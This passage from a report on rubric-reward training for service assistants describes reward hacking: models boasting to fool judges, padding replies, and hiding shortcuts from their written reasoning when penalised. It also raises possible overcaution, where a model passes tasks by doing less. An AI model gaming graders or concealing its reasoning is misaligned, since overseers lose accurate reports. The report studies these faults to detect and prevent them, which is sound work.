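POW3R, a method by Tyagi and colleagues, takes nearly the opposite approach by moving weight toward criteria on which the replies differ. *Rubric Dropout*, which Tyagi co-wrote, tested POW3R on the medical task. POW3R's late score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% with no intervention, and it scored below that baseline at every checkpoint compared. It also had the highest over-crediting of any run, at 42.2%.

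One possible reason is that when the model is just learning to game a criterion, only some replies use the trick. POW3R gives more weight to a criterion that divides the replies in this way, so the trick spreads faster. But the evidence is thin. The difference of 1.2 points is smaller than the gap between the two repeated dropout runs. The researchers also left out the smoothing that POW3R normally applies between rounds, and the dataset had no categories whose share of the reward it could hold fixed. POW3R's best checkpoint, at 31.0%, was about as good as the baseline's, so these results don't contradict its earlier gains, but they suggest that a company using it should check for gaming more often.

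### Criteria against known tricks

Developers can counter a known trick directly by adding a criterion that forbids it. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta while training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. In early runs, the model added claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, and these claims misled the judge. The researchers then added two questions to every rubric, one on whether the reply is free of oddities such as lengthy self-evaluation, and one on whether it is complete, with no last sentence cut off.

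They report that the two criteria stopped the self-praise and overlong replies, which came back when they left the criteria out. They give examples but no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. Their full method raised the model's score on their own benchmark from 51.4% to 58.1%, but that method also included a newly trained judge and rubric writer.

The all-or-nothing reward probably helped. A reply earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a reply with a single boast earned nothing. If the reward were the share of criteria met, a boast would lower it by only 0.1 on a rubric with ten criteria. Training with that reward gave 53.6% on the benchmark instead of 58.1%, although the benchmark also requires a reply to meet every criterion, which favours the all-or-nothing reward.

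When the reward is a weighted sum of criterion scores, the penalty for a trick has to be larger than the reward the trick gains. Adding more "avoid" criteria to a rubric that mostly rewards inclusion should reduce padding, but the medical studies of that imbalance did not test this change in training. The closest evidence for service work comes from Zhang, Feng and colleagues, whose shopping assistant invented far fewer product IDs once its rubrics included fixed criteria against such faults.

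A service company can use its own agents' complaints about the trained model to write criteria against specific tricks. These take little effort to write, but each stops only the trick it describes. A good service assistant often tells customers what it has checked, so a ban on self-evaluation should forbid "this answer fully meets your needs" but allow "I've checked your order". The judge can confuse the two, so the developer should test the criterion on ordinary replies before using it in training.

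### Adding criteria during training

Because nobody can list every trick in advance, *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write new criteria during training. In one example of the gaps this was meant to close, a question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. A reply that adds an irrelevant fact about acids gets full marks, as does one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

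Before each update, the method does the following for every request:

1. It samples eight replies from the current model and eight from a comparison model, which is either the starting model or the model from the previous step.
2. It pairs them, and o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Each criterion has to come from something in one of the two replies.
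3. It merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria, and adds them to the original rubric for that update.

The researchers justify this with a bound on how far training can go in the wrong direction. Let $g_U$ be the average update direction under the true reward and $g_R$ the direction under the rubric. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric lacks, then

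$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

The square root measures how sensitive the model's reply probabilities are to its parameters $\theta$, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total size of the missing weights. If criteria worth 5 points are missing and the method finds one worth 3, the bound shrinks by 60%. The result assumes the judge makes no mistakes and the new criteria belong to the true reward, so it doesn't cover over-crediting.

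They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general requests with rubrics written by people. Except in the first two rows, the table shows what they added to those rubrics:

| Reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Fixed criteria for all requests | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
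| New criteria from single replies | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| New criteria from pairs, using the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| New criteria from pairs, using the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The AlpacaEval score rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, but the gain was only 2.4 points after correcting for length. The human-written rubrics alone gained 16 points before the correction and none after it. Criteria from pairs of replies did better than criteria from single replies on all three measures, probably because a comparison shows the model what to look for. In a separate run on expert science and mathematics questions, new criteria from pairs raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 36.2% to 38.1%.

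These results show somewhat better replies, but they are only indirect evidence about gaming, because Rezaei and colleagues did not measure over-crediting or track how quality decays in long runs. Some of the new criteria, such as one that requires a reply to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", clearly target gaming.

The method takes more computation than dropout. Each request needs eight extra comparisons by o3-mini, and the judge has to check a rubric almost twice as long, since the general rubrics started with about ten criteria. The reward also changes constantly, so a rising reward is no longer evidence of progress. Rezaei and colleagues measured progress with a fixed set of human-written rubrics.

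Like those of *QUBRIC*, these automatic criteria could reward a customer service assistant for offering a voucher that the service policy forbids. A company could give the criteria-writing model the service policy and also have a person approve new criteria before they enter the reward. Reviewing criteria for every request would be slow, but the person could review only the criteria that recur across many conversations.

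### Stronger judges and narrower questions

A stronger training judge reduces over-crediting but does not address omissions from the rubric. At the prices in *Rubric Dropout*, using the reference judge for every reply would make judging cost about 20 times as much.

Training a judge is a possible compromise. He and colleagues had annotators mark each criterion as met or not met and explain why, then trained Llama 4 Maverick on these judgements. Its agreement with people, measured by an F1 score from 0 to 1, was 0.515 before training. Fine-tuning on about 5,000 prompts raised it to 0.656, and reinforcement learning with about 14,000 prompts raised it to 0.728, level with the reasoning model o3-mini (0.723). He and colleagues also found the trained judge harder to game than the original, but again support this with an example instead of a measurement. The main drawback of this approach is the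 annotation it requires.

Yu and colleagues reduced the judge's role instead. When a criterion concerns a definite value, a language model only extracts the value from the reply, and code compares it with the correct one. The model isn't given the correct value, because it might copy that value and credit a reply that doesn't contain it. For the remaining criteria, the judge gets a written reference but not the image, since it could otherwise work out the answer and read it into the reply. In the researchers' checks, comparing values in code and withholding information both reduced the number of criteria that failed replies were wrongly judged to meet.

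The same division would work for the refund case, although a criterion about sympathy still needs a judge. To check that a reply gives the right delivery date, one model could extract the date without access to the order record, and code could compare it with the record. A reply that only hints at the date would give the code nothing to compare. This addresses one of the most common judge errors, treating something implied as stated, without requiring a stronger model.

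### Leaving the written reasoning out of the reward

Penalising an assistant for gaming that appears in the reasoning it writes before replying is likely to hide the gaming instead of stopping it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

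*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often words related to gaming appeared, while solutions with signs of gaming became 26% more common. If that increase applies to shortcuts in general, shortcuts the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while those it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning gaming about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The penalized run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

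A service company can use the assistant's reasoning to find flawed criteria. For example, the assistant might write that a voucher will end the conversation quickly, and someone who reads this can fix the voucher criterion. If training teaches the assistant not to write such things, the company loses the warning, and the assistant may still offer the vouchers. Developers should hide the reasoning from the training judge and penalize only replies and tool calls. Google's penalty was accidental, so developers should also inspect a sample of the judge's actual inputs before training starts.

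## Testing whether the gains carry over to new tasks

An assistant can earn a high reward in training and still do badly with new rules or customers. A developer can check for this with five tests, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. The examples assume an assistant trained on cases like the headphone refund.

1. **New prompts with the same kind of criteria.** The assistant answers refund requests it hasn't seen, and the training judge grades them with similar rubrics. This detects memorised answers but not gaming, because a trick that fooled the judge in training will still fool it.
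2. **A different judge.** An unrelated model or a program grades the replies. This exposes tricks that only work on the training judge. If the new judge uses the same rubrics, though, it misses whatever they leave out.
3. **A different task or company.** The assistant works for an airline, say, with other rules and tools, and someone else decides what counts as success.
4. **Human experts.** People who know the work compare replies from the original and trained models. They can notice faults that no criterion covers, but they can only read a limited number of cases.
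5. **Live customers.** The company measures how many real problems the assistant solves. Customers may not notice a broken rule, so this test can't replace the others.

### From food delivery to airline bookings

Gao and colleagues at Meituan tested their assistant on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with retail, airline and telecom tasks. They had trained it only on food-delivery complaints, where its one action was to issue a voucher. On τ²-bench it had to follow rules and use tools it hadn't seen before. In retail and airline tasks, a program checks the final state of the database and whether the assistant gave the customer the required information, so the assistant can't raise its score by flattering a judge.

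The table shows the success rates of the 14B model. The numbers of solved tasks are calculated from the percentages:

| | Retail (114 tasks) | Airline (50 tasks) | Telecom (114 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.7% (51) | 16.0% (8) | 17.5% (20) |
| Imitation of human agents | 43.9% (50) | 20.0% (10) | 20.2% (23) |
| InteractCS-RL | 47.4% (54) | 28.0% (14) | 24.6% (28) |

In total, the trained model solved 17 more of the 278 tasks than the untrained model, and 13 more than the model trained by imitation. These are small differences. If two equally good models each solve a share $p$ of $n$ tasks, and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

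$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.45$ and $n = 114$, the standard error of the difference between two success rates is 6.6 percentage points, so the 2.7-point gain in retail could easily be chance. The 12-point gain in airline tasks is larger but amounts to only six more tasks solved. The 7B model also improved in all three areas, solving 6, 3 and 5 more tasks than its imitation-trained version. Gains in all six comparisons suggest a real improvement, although the comparisons come from only two trained models.

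The airline result may partly reflect caution. Gao and colleagues found that the 14B model carried out 75 of the expected actions in airline tasks both before and after training, even though it solved six more tasks afterward. Some of these tasks ask for something the rules forbid, and an agent passes them by leaving the database unchanged. The trained model may therefore have learned to make fewer wrong changes, which is useful, or simply to do less. In retail tasks, it carried out more of the expected actions after training, 355 compared with 337 before.

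The results also don't show which part of the reward helped on τ²-bench, because the researchers tested versions without the per-turn principles or without the voucher penalty only on food-delivery complaints.

The trained model is far behind the leading ones. On October 29, 2026, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page ranked Claude Fable 5 first on airline tasks with 79.9%, while the much older Qwen2.5 72B scored 24.2%. For retail and telecom tasks, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* and *Tau2 Telecom* give older standings, in which Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 91.9% and 99.3%, respectively. Scores from different pages are only roughly comparable because they depend on which model plays the customer.

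Some of the tasks may also have been faulty. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original benchmark have known problems, such as wrong answer keys. The maintainers released corrected task sets in March 2026 (systems-analysis.ru, *Τ bench*), after Gao and colleagues had published their results.

### Expert-written rubrics on outside benchmarks

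Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI wrote a set of 1,000 training prompts called ComplexConstraints. Each prompt puts many requirements in one message, such as interdependent conditions on a schedule, and comes with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of the prompts. The reward was the share of criteria that GPT-5-mini judged the response to have met.

| Test | Before training | After training |
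|---|---|---|
| About 100 held-out prompts, share of criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF, tasks passed | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge, tasks passed | 41.1% | 51.2% |

On the held-out prompts, the trained model nearly matched an untrained Qwen3 model about 60 times its size (73.9%). ComplexConstraints also has a public benchmark of 75 prompts, but the researchers report results on it only for existing models. The best of these met every criterion on 40.4% of the prompts. The 15.5-point gain was therefore measured on prompts set aside from the training collection, not on the public benchmark.

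The other two benchmarks are stronger tests because other researchers wrote their criteria and chose their judges. On AdvancedIF, the model's score for following standing instructions given before the conversation starts rose from 22.5% to 34.9%. This result is especially relevant to service work because companies give their assistants such instructions. On MultiChallenge, which has longer conversations, the model's score for remembering earlier instructions rose from 23.6% to 45.7%, although every training prompt was a single message. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of 20 requirements takes the same skill whether they arrive in one message or over several turns. They didn't test this explanation, and they trained only one model, once.

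Another Surge AI experiment is much closer to customer service. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) built a simulated support department for a fictional seller of computer parts. The simulation has more than 2,500 linked records, including orders, warranties and company rules, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. They trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 support tasks. The reward was again the share of expert-written criteria met.

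| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 150 held-out CoreCraft tasks, every criterion met | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| τ²-bench retail | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, parallel calls | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The retail result is the most direct evidence here that rubric training at one company can help at another. The two shops have different rules and records, and τ²-bench doesn't use the training judge. The gain is about eight tasks, so chance could explain some of it, but the model improved on every outside test. On Toolathlon, the number of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 10 to 19 out of 108.

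In CoreCraft, the judge graded only the final response. A model that opened an order before verifying the customer would lose no points, in training or on the held-out tasks, if its answer was correct. The database check in τ²-bench would catch a wrong refund but might miss a skipped identity check, because skipping it needn't change any records. The gains therefore show better task completion but provide little evidence about whether the assistant followed the required procedure.

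The researchers credit the gains to the realistic tasks, the variety and the expert rubrics, but they left the training runs that would separate these causes to future work. They didn't train a model in the same simulation with simpler rubrics or a different reward.

### Research plans judged by experts

The best human evidence comes from a task far from customer service. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues at Meta trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. A language model extracted a research goal and ten criteria from each of a set of published papers. A frozen copy of the starting model judged the plans, crediting a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, on topics such as specific detail and wasted effort. A plan could earn at most one point, and it lost one point if it was longer than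 750 words.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 new goals. Three experts judged each pair, and the study took 225 hours.

| Question | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is the more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
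| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, so the trained model won often, but usually by a small margin. Its plans met more requirements but were more complicated. A company that asked experts only for an overall preference would have missed this tradeoff.

Scores from a stronger judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, had shown early signs of the problem. During training, the plans' scores for efficient use of money and effort rose under the training judge but fell under Claude 4 Sonnet. The two judges' overall scores also began to diverge around step 120, and the researchers used the version saved at step 100.

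The experts judged only the model trained on machine-learning goals, and only on goals from that field, so their verdicts don't show whether the gains transfer to other fields. To test transfer, Goel and colleagues used three language models that graded with rubrics. These graders scored a model trained on medical goals 15% higher, in relative terms, than the original model on machine-learning goals. But when a panel of language models followed the human study's instructions, its agreement with the experts was only 0.30 after correcting for chance. Verdicts on individual plans are therefore unreliable, though the average scores are still useful.

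### Does better dialogue mean more solved problems?

A company could save money by testing only how well the assistant talks, if that reliably predicted how many problems it solves. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) compares the two measures for nine existing models. Each model handled 2,620 conversations with a simulated user, who began with a vague request and then made two follow-up requests. A single judge model scored the dialogue on consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability, and decided in separate calls whether the assistant had resolved each request.

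The models' rankings by dialogue score and by share of requests resolved had a correlation of only 0.23, where 1 would mean an identical order. GPT-5.4-mini had the best dialogue score but resolved 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest rate. GLM-5.2 came seventh for dialogue but second for resolved requests, with 67.9%. In one conversation, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.925 out of 1 for dialogue while failing all three requests. It made the fewest tool calls of any model, which helped its efficiency score whether or not it found what the user wanted.

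With only nine models, though, one model can change the correlation a lot. Without GPT-5.4-mini, it rises to 0.64. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first for resolved requests and second for dialogue. The two measures are probably related, but too loosely for one to replace the other. The study also compares different models, so it can't show whether the measures change together when a single model is trained.

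The judge's verdicts on resolved requests agreed fairly well with those of human annotators (0.68 after correcting for chance), but its dialogue scores agreed less well (0.53). The judge had only the tool results for the current request, so it sometimes marked an assistant's correct reuse of information from an earlier request as an error. This may have lowered the scores for follow-up requests.

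### The strongest test each study passed

| Study | Strongest test passed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's OlaMind | Live customers | The model in the live tests may not have been trained with a rubric |
| Goel and colleagues, research plans | Human experts | Experts judged only the field used in training |
| Mehta and colleagues, CoreCraft | Different company | No run with another reward |
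| Gao and colleagues, InteractCS-RL | Different company | Few extra tasks solved, and no run isolates the principles |
| Mehta and colleagues, ComplexConstraints | Different task | One training run |
| RUBAS | Different task | Ordinary tool calling got worse for two of three models |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, medical model with the strong judge | Different judge | Judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model |

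Although OlaMind is at the top of the table, CoreCraft provides better evidence about rubric rewards in service work, because its model was certainly trained with a rubric reward. The table isn't ordered by how much evidence each study provides about rubrics.

### Designing a sound test

A service company should test its assistant with rules that differ from those in training. In the refund case, it could change the return period from 30 days to 14 or 60 and see whether the assistant's answer changes. An assistant that still mentions 30 days has memorised the old rule instead of reading the new one. Some of the new rules should allow what the old ones forbade, such as an exception for customers who were in hospital. Otherwise, an assistant that refuses everything will look compliant. The company can also use a ready-made benchmark such as *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026), which has 555 tasks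 from nine areas of business and programs that check the actions, their order, the reply and the records that must stay unchanged. The best of the sixteen systems tested passed 83.6%.

The judge should be unrelated to the one used in training, and code should check any action that changes a record. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared a judge model with the database check on τ²-bench. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked again but agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of conversations. In 11 conversations the agent made a forbidden change, and the judge passed at least 10 of them, even when given the service policy. A stronger judge passed 6 of the 11. A simple program that compared the expected changes with the actual ones caught all 11.

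To learn whether the rubric caused the gain, the company needs a matched run with a single-score reward. The two runs should share a starting model, requests and budget, and the model that assigns the single score should also receive the service policy and the tool log. If only the rubric's judge receives them, the comparison measures the value of that information as well as the rubric's. None of the outside tests described above included such a run.

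The company should repeat each training run with several random seeds, which change things like the replies the model samples and the order of the requests. Two runs of the same method in *Rubric Dropout* ended 3.1 points apart, more than the 2.7-point retail gain at Meituan. Quality can also fall late in training, so comparing only the final versions could mislead.

Repeated attempts at the same task measure how reliable a trained model is, not whether its gains carry over to new tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Guy (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%, a gap of about 9 points. But Claude Opus 5 solved 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts, compared with 17.6% for Kimi-K3. Testing each task only once would have missed most of this difference.

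Finally, the company should report every objective separately and decide in advance how far each may fall. It might accept a slightly less warm tone but no increase in skipped identity checks. The objectives should include cost and delay. After training in CoreCraft, GLM 4.6 averaged 33.2 turns per Toolathlon task, up from 27.9. The researchers interpret this as more thorough work, but in a live chat it could mean a longer wait for the customer.
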